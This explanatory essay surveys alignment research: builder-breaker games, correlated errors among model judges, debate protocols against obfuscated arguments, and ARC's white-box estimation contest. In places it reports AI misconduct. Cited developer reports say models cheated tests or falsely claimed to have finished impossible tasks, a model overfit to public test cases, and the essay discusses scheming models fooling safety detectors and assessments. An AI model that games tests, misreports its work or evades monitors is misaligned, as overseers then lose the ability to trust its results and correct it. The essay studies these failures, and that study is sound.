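In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), the critic's role was to help the solver. The question was whether AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak rules into a strong one, always settles into a repeating cycle. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs and checked them, while Claude Opus 4.6 read the attempts and suggested what to try next. Claude's first four summaries produced no progress. The fifth offered a choice between constructing a particular kind of counterexample and proving a rule that Claude thought was probably false,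 and this led to the counterexample. People managed the search by choosing which suggestions to follow and when to give up on them, and they verified the result.

### When a solver plays the breaker

Program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet an exact specification, uses the counterexample-guided search that a commenter compared to Christiano's method. The breaker is a solver, software that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Each new program must be correct on every failing input the solver has found so far.

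Suppose the program has to return the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The specification says that the output must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The search might go like this:

| Round | Program | Failing input | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Return y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Return 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
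| 4 | Return x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | If x > y, return x; otherwise return y | None exists | | |

The programs in rounds 3 and 4 are like empirical fixes, since they have passed every test so far for reasons that have little to do with the task. In round 5 the solver proves that none of the possible inputs fails, and there are about 18 quintillion of them if x and y are 32-bit numbers.

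Language models can play the solver's part when software checks their proofs. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to find counterexamples and prove them in the proof-checking language Lean. To make practice problems, they took theorems with known proofs and deleted one condition from each. For example, if H₁ and H₂ together imply C, and H₁ is deleted, the model has to find something that satisfies H₂ but not C. Any such example must violate H₁, so a model could earn part of the reward by proving that its example violates H₁.

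This produced about 575,000 practice problems, and the trained model's first-attempt success rate was 47 to 74 percent higher, in relative terms, than the strongest competitor's. The reward still had a loophole, because Lean checks that a counterexample exists, but the proof can use a different example from the one the model proposed.

Researchers could make a few exercises like this from proven alignment results. In ARC's backdoor game, for example, the attacker must choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Someone could delete this rule and ask a breaker to find the attack it prevents. But there are few such results, and no method for eliciting latent knowledge is known to work, so that problem has no working method to delete a condition from.

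An alignment version of program synthesis would need a formal definition of an honest reporter and a description of the possible predictors that a solver could search. ARC has neither for the ELK game. The game's cases are stories, so nobody can test a new method by running it on the old cases, and the players have to argue about each one again.

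## What it shows when no counterexample is found

A solver can prove that a program has no failing input. In ARC's game a method wins when the breaker runs out of ideas, either because the method is sound or because the breaker missed something. Bayes' rule weighs these two possibilities:

P(flawed | survived) = P(flawed) × P(survived | flawed) / P(survived).

The numbers that follow are only an illustration. Suppose 90 percent of methods at this stage have a flaw, ten breakers work independently, each has a 30 percent chance of finding any given flaw, and a sound method always survives. All ten miss a flaw with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so

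P(flawed | survived) = (0.9 × 0.028) / (0.9 × 0.028 + 0.1) ≈ 0.20.

Ten failed attacks have lowered the probability of a flaw from 90 percent to 20 percent. But if the breakers share a blind spot that covers a fifth of all flaws, the probability falls only to about 67 percent. Flaws inside the blind spot always survive, so P(survived | flawed) rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028, or about 0.22.

| Breakers who found nothing | Chance of a flaw if they are independent | Chance of a flaw if they share the blind spot |
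|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 87% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 20% | 67% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 64% |

If all the breakers share the blind spot, the figure cannot fall below 64 percent, however many there are. An eleventh breaker of the same kind lowers it by less than one percentage point. An eleventh breaker without the blind spot, but with the same 30 percent chance of finding each flaw, lowers it to 58 percent.

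The starting probability of a flaw matters too. If 99 percent of methods were flawed, a method would still have a 74 percent chance of being flawed after ten independent breakers found nothing. A starting probability that high is not absurd, given how many strategies for eliciting latent knowledge ARC and its contest entrants have seen fail.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Ten copies of one model have the same weights. Random sampling and different instructions will lead them to different ideas, but if the model never learned some fact about transistors, no copy can use it in a counterexample. ARC's report is probably in the model's training data, so the copies may all begin with its counterexamples.

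Nobody seems to have measured this for breakers of alignment proposals. In the closest experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh copies of that model together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one fresh copy and one GPT-5.4 reviewer found 56.7 percent. When the same model did both reviews, about 52 percent of the errors found by at least one review were found by both. The overlap was 37 to 46 percent when different models did the reviews.

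So copies of the same model miss different things, though less often than different models do. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two GPT-5.4 reviews, so some of its advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. A team of better breakers would find more flaws, but a flaw that one of them missed would be more likely to escape the others too.

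Judging whether a case is plausible is more like forecasting than answering exam questions, and language models make very similar errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

A correlation can be converted into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

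k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. However many similar models joined them, the panel could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and people often disagree about these questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on a different task, choosing the better of two replies, the panel was again equivalent to only about two independent judges.

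*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tests a partial remedy in which a separate method of verification replaces one of seven model judges. This raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on questions where the vote was 4–3. But the new method has only one vote, so it cannot correct a mistake that all the other judges make.

### When the judge is the weak point

The judge's errors affect the calculation in the same way as the breakers'. If a judge would dismiss every valid counterexample to a fifth of the flaws, those flaws survive no matter who finds them, and the probability of a flaw again stays near 67 percent.

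Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect such errors in automated alignment research, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Before deploying a new system, developers need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the system is to be scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
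2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise tasks, such as deciding how relevant a test is to alignment, and combining pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.
3. Research that people produce, or train agents to produce, will therefore contain errors that they do not notice.
4. Errors in agents' research will be harder to notice than errors in human research.
5. Developers might therefore deploy a misaligned system in the sincere belief that it is safe.

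The comparison between agents and people depends mostly on the fourth step, which Bowkis and colleagues support mainly with argument rather than measurements. Each of their main reasons applies to disputes over counterexamples. For example, in the case that the judge left undecided earlier, people run experiments with the AI's own sensors, and the breaker supposes that the AI no longer needs those sensors after the theft. The builder might reply that this is implausible because an AI will always have further plans that require working sensors.

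Their first reason is optimization against human approval. A builder rewarded based on the judge's rulings could learn that this judge dismisses any case that seems to need several coincidences, and describe every case that way. A breaker could learn to add vivid details, which often make a story more convincing even though each one can only make it less probable. If this raised the share of flaws in the judge's blind spot from a fifth to half, a proposal that survived ten breakers would have an 82 percent chance of containing a flaw.

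A builder whose method is broken also has an impossible task, and models sometimes handle such tasks badly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Few human researchers would do this, so a reviewer might not think to check. In the dispute about sensors, a breaker's story might have the AI use a camera to learn that the theft is over, even though that camera had been disabled earlier in the story. A judge would see the error if somebody pointed it out, but might not look for it in an otherwise expert argument.

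People may be unable to check some arguments because the arguments rely on concepts people do not have. This is a particular problem in eliciting latent knowledge, where many counterexamples involve predictors that describe the world in unfamiliar terms. If the builder argues that no such predictor could work without sensors, and the argument depends on how the predictor represents its plans, the judge may have no way to evaluate it.

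The last reason is that failed attacks can be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each conclude a model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. A judge might likewise dismiss twenty counterexamples because each requires an AI that can do without its sensors. The record would list twenty failed attacks, but a single discovery about sensors could make all twenty counterexamples viable again.

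### Flaws that nobody can locate

A judge can also face an argument that both players know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*, after testing debates between people on physics questions.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. An honest debater uses a reliable test to prove that it has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one could factor the number.

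Barnes and Christiano think a judge could recognize this trick, since searching for factors is obviously hard. They worry more about a general method for defending a wrong answer. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but the honest debater doesn't know which one.

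An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to the judge. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably free of errors, the other says there must be an error somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct.

Suppose a builder gives a 1,000-step argument that a breaker's predictor could never exist. If a single wrong step would ruin the argument, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it. If it would take at least 100 wrong steps to ruin the argument, and 100 are wrong, the judge has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough, or robust enough, for random checks to expose a fatal problem. The exception would be an argument in which the debaters can reliably find any flaw.

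A judge who accepts every argument without a known error will let some broken methods survive. Rejecting every long argument prevents this, but it also rejects some sound methods. ARC's game leans towards the stricter choice, because a breaker's case stands until the builder shows that it is implausible. But a breaker can obfuscate too, by describing a world so elaborate that nobody can find the contradiction in it. Christiano's story about an AI that simulated every atom contained a contradiction that he noticed only later.

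### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a debate in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how much of her argument he believes:

1. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
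3. Alice chooses one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with the chosen claim, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

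Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten smaller ones, nine of them true, and neither player can tell which is false. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself.

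The protocol has two guarantees. If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, needing only moderately more computation than she does, who limits her average score to

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

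where η is a small margin. Alice's best policy is therefore to give right answers.

A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. In a proof with twelve steps, one wrong step is enough to change the conclusion, so ρ = 12. With d levels of argument, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d. For three levels, that is about 64 debates for the studies and 1,700 for the proof.

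In ARC's game, this would help a breaker who suspected that the builder's long rebuttal was wrong but could not say where. The breaker could give low probabilities to many steps, and the builder would need several separate reasons for the conclusion instead of one long chain. Even so, a judge could rely on the result only under some demanding conditions:

- Alice has to know the correct answers to all the smaller claims in her honest argument.
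- Bob has to be about as capable as Alice. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the authors' summary of the work, Irving says that the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model.
- The person who judges the last round must not be systematically biased. Irving calls this a big issue, and notes that many organizations plan to use such methods for automated safety research, where people "love to be optimistic" about new schemes.
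- One dispute is not enough. The guarantee against dishonesty is an average over many questions, and the judge can still be wrong about any particular counterexample. A worst-case method needs the judge to be right about the one case that breaks it.

Stability can come from having enough independent evidence, but independence is hard to check. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note with algebra simple enough to check by hand, works out what happens when many pieces of evidence share a hidden assumption that is false with probability ε. Each piece looks as reliable as before, but a majority vote among them fails with probability ε however many there are. This is the same problem as with the ten breakers.

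Barnes, commenting on the summary, praised the proof but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. The protocol rejects fragile honest arguments along with obfuscated ones, whereas the original problem was to tell the two apart. She added that even telling them apart would not fully solve eliciting latent knowledge, because a model might know things for which there is no argument people can understand. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, likewise describes the 2025 result as covering a class of problems with sufficiently stable parts.

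It is also unclear whether training would find the right Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he exists by describing how to construct him, but the construction requires already having the true answers. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model to play Alice and Bob on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches. They doubt that the model's small size is the whole explanation, though an experiment with one small model cannot settle this.

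A flaw in the theory itself went unnoticed for a while. The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error. The revised paper is dated July 2026.

### Which disputes are easier to judge

Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing up a hard task helps if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. They leave open how often this is true of alignment research. In the builder–breaker game it depends on what the players disagree about:

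| Dispute | What the judge has to examine |
|---|---|
| Does the case contradict itself? | The statements that the builder says are inconsistent |
| Does the case apply to this version of the method? | The case and the written method |
| Would training favour the honest reporter over the bad one? | Their answers to the training questions, and any penalties |
| Could a future AI think in this way? | Knowledge about AI systems that do not exist yet |
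| Have the breakers searched thoroughly enough? | The whole record, and whatever is missing from it |

The first three disputes are usually easier to judge than a safety assessment. The judge has a short text to examine, and the players can point to the sentence that matters. For example, the judge can confirm that the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers whenever the camera shows the truth, without deciding how likely either is to arise. One sound counterexample is also enough to reject a method under the worst-case criterion, so the judge does not have to combine it with other evidence or estimate how correlated the pieces of evidence are.

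The fourth dispute is harder because a case can be free of contradictions and still be far-fetched, and experienced researchers disagreed in earlier exchanges about which cases are too far-fetched. A judge can simplify the dispute by asking which assumption the players disagree about and ruling only on that. But if the assumption is that an AI will always need its sensors, there may be no experiment that can settle it and no expert whose opinion deserves much confidence.

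Deciding that the breakers have searched enough is nearly as hard as a safety assessment. Accepting a method means concluding something about all the cases nobody proposed, and the judge has to estimate both how good the breakers are and how similar their blind spots are. To do this, the judge could copy Song's design by giving the breakers methods with known flaws and counting how many they find. This could replace the invented 30 percent with a measurement and reveal some flaws that every breaker misses. It would probably still overestimate the breakers, because somebody would already have thought of all the planted flaws.

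## From a worst-case research problem to a public contest

Every case in ARC's game about eliciting latent knowledge is a story that somebody has to judge. Since 2022 ARC has been looking for versions of the problem that could be settled mathematically instead. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC discussed an early attempt, ARC's 2022 plan to check whether a model's output came about for the normal reason. To define "normal", ARC wanted to formalize the rough arguments mathematicians use to estimate things they cannot prove. Michael Winer wrote in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture and that ARC had mostly set it aside.

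In 2025 ARC chose a narrower target, which Eric Neyman explains in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). He starts from a simple plan for making a model safe, in which developers build a detector that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They then search for the kinds of input most likely to lead to a catastrophic output, and train the model to make such outputs less likely on those inputs.

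One weakness of this plan is that a clever enough model could fool the detector. Another is that a rare catastrophe would almost never turn up among sampled inputs, so developers could not tell whether training was making it rarer. ARC now works mainly on the second, and wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's internal structure, without waiting for one to happen in a test.

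### Three rare conditions

Suppose the detector raises the alarm only if an output meets three conditions at once, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who could only run the model would need about 10¹⁸ runs to expect a single alarm. Someone who knew how the detector worked could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply them. The estimate would be very rough, since each condition would occur only about once, but even a hundred times as many runs would be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

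The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If each of the other conditions had an even chance of holding whenever the first one held, the true probability would be one in four million, which is 250 billion times the estimate. Sampling the conditions separately would not reveal the mistake. Multiplying the probabilities therefore has to be justified by a reason, found in the structure of the model and its inputs, to treat the conditions as independent.

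### The matching sampling principle

Few networks will divide this neatly, but ARC conjectures that an algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling by reasoning from a network's structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

In the formal version, a network with parameters θ turns a context c and a random input x into a number M_θ(c, x), which might be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. An estimator G tries to work out the average of this number over x, with the help of an explanation π. For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is a short explanation π such that, for every tolerance ε > 0:

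1. G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. The average over c of (G's estimate − the true average over x)² is at most ε² × the average over c of the variance over x.
3. G is mechanistic.

One estimator G has to work for every network with the same architecture, because "there is an estimator" comes before "for every θ". The explanation π comes later, so it can differ for each network. "Short" means that the length of π is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. Neyman expects the explanations to be about as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves, which does not matter because only G has to use them. Most other interpretability research aims for partial explanations that people can understand.

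The first two conditions require G to do at least as well as sampling. The average of n random runs has an expected squared error of variance/n, which equals ε² × variance when n is 1/ε². If ε is 0.01, G has time for about 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, sampling would typically be off by half a percentage point, so G's typical error must be no larger.

ARC asks about the same network in many random contexts because, if G only had to estimate one number, π could simply contain that number. A short explanation has no room for all the answers, so it has to contain something about the network that helps with most of them. G may still do badly in a few contexts, because the second condition concerns the average.

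ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour you have seen. Suppose you estimate from a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that G tries. Sampling would give an average of 1. Without an explanation of why the network outputs 1, a mechanistic estimator would count only the inputs it had checked and give 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs.

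This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but training selects a model's weights partly for how good its behaviour looks to people, so a deceptive model's good record would mean little. A person must still judge what counts as mechanistic, because the term has not been defined. Neyman thinks ARC's opinions on this are firm enough to guide its own research, but a team of agents would need them in writing.

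ARC believes the principle because it thinks surprising regularities always have causes. Neyman imagines a circuit that takes 100 bits. By a rough argument, it should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 percent, a difference that about 10,000 samples could detect. Different parts of the circuit might use the same bits, in which case π can specify this. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Then π can list those bits, and G can try every combination.

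If G had time for only 512 combinations, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle requires it only to match sampling. Neyman expects much larger gains on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so ARC has a second version of the principle in which another algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation as the network develops. This algorithm may take about as long as the training. Neyman calls doubling the cost "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe", though it is much more than the small overhead Christiano had in mind in 2021. Monitoring training is also ARC's response to its own theorem that obfuscated circuits can have weaknesses no efficient method could find by examining the finished circuit.

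### From every network to random ones

Because the principle covers every θ, it has to hold even for weights chosen to make estimation as hard as possible. Most of ARC's results concern an easier, average-case version, in which the weights are random and an estimator only has to match sampling on average over them. Formally, the weights take the place of the context c, and θ is empty. The estimator can therefore fail on a few networks. It also needs no explanation, because training has not put any structure into the weights.

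By late 2025, ARC had estimators that competed with sampling on several random problems, and it believed random networks were among them. It had only a partial solution for a network with a single trained layer. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and passing it to an estimator, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

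Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he describes its research as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely to be true. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent, but he thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a good chance it will find out within six to twelve months. The ELK game offered no similar chance of recognising failure early, since a builder who kept losing could always hope that the next idea would work.

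### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In late May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the random-network problem to the public, beginning with a warm-up round. According to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), each entrant submits a program that receives the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network made of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The program has to estimate the average output of each neuron in the final layer when the inputs are random noise.

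| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prizes for the best scores | None | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic idea | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

In all three rounds, the allowance is enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) says the reference answers took about 15,000 times as much computation, or roughly a billion runs. Entrants can use any method, including sampling. A software library counts the arithmetic operations, so a faster computer gives no advantage.

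AIcrowd's *Scoring model* gives the formula for each network:

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, operations used / operations allowed).

AIcrowd averages this over the test networks, and the lowest score wins. If a program exceeds its allowance on a network, AIcrowd replaces its answers with zeros. Halving a plain sampler's runs doubles its squared error but also halves its operations, so its score stays the same until it uses less than a tenth of the allowance. The score therefore depends on how much accuracy a method gets out of each operation. For the final ranking, AIcrowd runs the programs again on networks that nobody has seen.

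Another reason for the contest was that ARC had noticed it could now make progress on some of its core problems by raising a well-defined score, and that language models were rapidly getting better at this kind of work. It encouraged entrants to use the models as much as they liked. ARC was unsure whether it would learn anything general from programs written mostly by language models, but thought the experiment was worthwhile.

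### ARC's own method

ARC expected the best programs to avoid sampling altogether, as its own method, cumulant propagation, does. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution, beginning with averages, variances and the correlations between pairs of variables. Third-order cumulants describe features such as lopsidedness. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates those of each layer in turn.

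For example, suppose a neuron in the first layer has two inputs, with weights 3 and 4. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their weighted sum is also normal, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Setting negative sums to zero gives an average output of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This calculation is exact and takes only a few operations, whereas an average over 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.3.

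In the second layer the sums are no longer exactly normal, because negative values in their inputs have been set to zero. The method therefore has to approximate, and the errors build up from layer to layer. Keeping more cumulants reduces the errors but takes more computation. ARC had shown that cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide networks but breaks down as they get deeper, and it hoped entrants would improve on this.

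### What the entrants did

In the warm-up, the best programs were mostly variants of ARC's third-order method, with small neural networks added to correct its estimates. For Phase 1, ARC made the contest's networks four times deeper, expecting this to favor methods that went beyond basic cumulant propagation. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling.

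*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is the most detailed account of Phase 1. Its author, an entrant, used a language model to help digest dozens of forum posts and reports. According to the census's first version, one team found that ARC's third-order method improved accuracy 46-fold over a simpler version with four layers, but only 1.3-fold with 32. Errors in the estimated averages persisted from layer to layer, so they added up over all 32.

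One of the better entries, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), instead chose its inputs more carefully. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles every output, so the length of an input can be handled exactly and only its direction needs sampling. The entry replaced random directions with a fixed set spread very evenly over all possible directions, and did about four times as well as plain sampling. At least three other teams built essentially the same set. Another entrant then proved that, for an idealized network of infinite width, no fixed set of this size with positive weights could improve on it by more than about 0.02 percent.

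Cumulants were still useful as a correction. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi ran the network on a similar set of directions and also estimated the averages at the ninth layer analytically. If the sample averages there were higher than the analytic estimates, the program lowered its final estimate. This reduced the error by about 18 percent and helped on 34 of the 50 public networks. By contrast, *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* used cumulants for the whole estimate and did worse than plain sampling.

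| Phase 1 method | Public score | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilized cumulant propagation | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 times worse |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Evenly spread directions | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 times better |
| Evenly spread directions with an analytic correction | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 times better |
| Top remaining entry, method unpublished | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 times better |

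The top entry in the table was originally third, behind two entries with much better scores that no published technique could explain. Those two entries disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the public leaderboard, and nobody has publicly explained how they worked. One entrant also disclosed a bug that made the counting library undercount a certain operation by about half. The entrant's best public score relied on this bug, so they declared that entry invalid and did not select it for the final ranking.

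ARC had warned from the start that people could cheat the operation counter. The problem has an exact mathematical answer, but entrants still found gaps in the contest rules. For Phase 2, AIcrowd therefore banned all computation outside the counting library and added checks by software, agents and people.

### Dead ends on the record

Several entrants published long lists of failed ideas. One documented 69, each with the measurement that ruled it out. These lists resemble the record of a builder–breaker game and are useful to later entrants, though they don't count toward the leaderboard.

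An entrant called trim_qewas found a way to rule out many ideas at once, by replacing one quantity inside a working program with its true value, which is available in tests but not in the contest, and seeing how much the score improves. No idea that works only by estimating this quantity better can improve the score by more than this. With perfect averages and correlations at every layer, the program would still have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, about three times worse than the top remaining entry. The experiment therefore ruled out every method that only improves these estimates, including any that nobody had proposed yet. ARC's breakers try to do the same with a good test case, but they have to argue for the result rather than measure it as trim_qewas did.

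Another entrant, keenanpepper, trained a network on about half a million random examples to predict the averages without sampling. Later tests showed that the design's central component contributed almost nothing but used 61 percent of the program's computation. Deleting it would have improved the score by a factor of 1.3.

### What language models contributed

Language models did much of the work in many of the published entries. For *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the report, while a person directed the research and reviewed the results. The entrant keenanpepper listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. Another entrant, andrei_bulzan, used billions of tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) and reported never touching a line of code.

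The models needed supervision. In one project, GPT-5.5 improved its score by fitting its program to the public test cases. The entrant noticed the sudden improvement and asked a different model to investigate, and that model identified the overfitting. andrei_bulzan warned that loops of model-driven work tend to get stuck on small improvements to one approach, and suspected that many teams had arrived at similar designs partly because they were using similar models. If that is right, several teams finding the same solution is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, much as ten similar breakers are less useful than ten independent ones.

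The contest had no comparison group of entrants working without AI, so its results can't show how much the models added. The published reports are also a biased sample. One entrant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had better scores than their own, and almost all of those 864 were undocumented. People competing for the score prizes had a good reason to keep their methods secret.

### Phase 2

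ARC made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would have a better chance of beating sampling. Measurements by jamesrahenry suggest this should have worked. With 256 neurons per layer, a simple analytic method and plain sampling performed about equally well at a depth of 32 layers. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the analytic method stayed ahead to at least 48 layers, and the Phase 2 networks have only 16.

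By 10 September one entrant had built on ARC's third-order method to reach an error of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ with a quarter of the allowance. The leading programs were slightly more accurate and used about 15 percent of the allowance. Submissions closed on 17 October, and according to an entrant the winners were due on 15 November. But neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have announced the winners of either phase by early December, so it is not yet known how well the leading methods work on unseen networks.

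ARC's change to the networks also changed which kind of method would win. ARC had said that it ultimately wanted the best-performing algorithm, whatever that was, and the Phase 1 leaderboard included some very good ones. But evenly spread inputs do not help with ARC's original problem, because a program that runs a network on 66,000 of them will still almost certainly miss an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

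### A prize for understanding

The separate prize for an algorithmic idea was meant to address this gap between a good score and useful research. Under ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), it will go to the method that ARC judges to have most improved its understanding of how to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights. ARC is less interested in entries that depend on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code. It plans to start with the reports on the highest-scoring entries and look for the one in which new mechanistic ideas made the largest difference.

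Entrants have to disclose how they used language models. If they do not really know why their program works, they should label their explanation as guesswork, for instance by saying that a model suggested it and whether anyone checked it. ARC may skip a report that confidently makes doubtful claims. The contest therefore has two task formats, one in which a program computes the score and one in which people read an argument and decide whether it has taught them anything.

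ARC also chose the contest's networks to keep curve-fitting from winning. The organizers said they did not use trained networks because entrants could spend a great deal of computing power beforehand fitting a formula that predicts a network's average output from its weights, which would be much harder for mechanistic methods to beat. Such a formula would be an empirical fix and might fail on networks trained in a different way. Curve-fitting did much worse on random networks, where keenanpepper's program scored about three times worse than plain sampling.

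The organizers also think random networks are the right place to start. They expect trained networks to contain all the mess of random ones plus a lot of additional structure, and they think researchers who cannot analyse the mess will never be sure what they have missed. They describe this as a judgement call, supported by examples, some philosophical reasoning and the lack of a convincing counterexample. If random networks turn out to be too hard, the organizers would like to find out soon and give up.

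### A counterexample from an AI

On 4 December 2026 ARC reported that an AI had refuted one of its conjectures.

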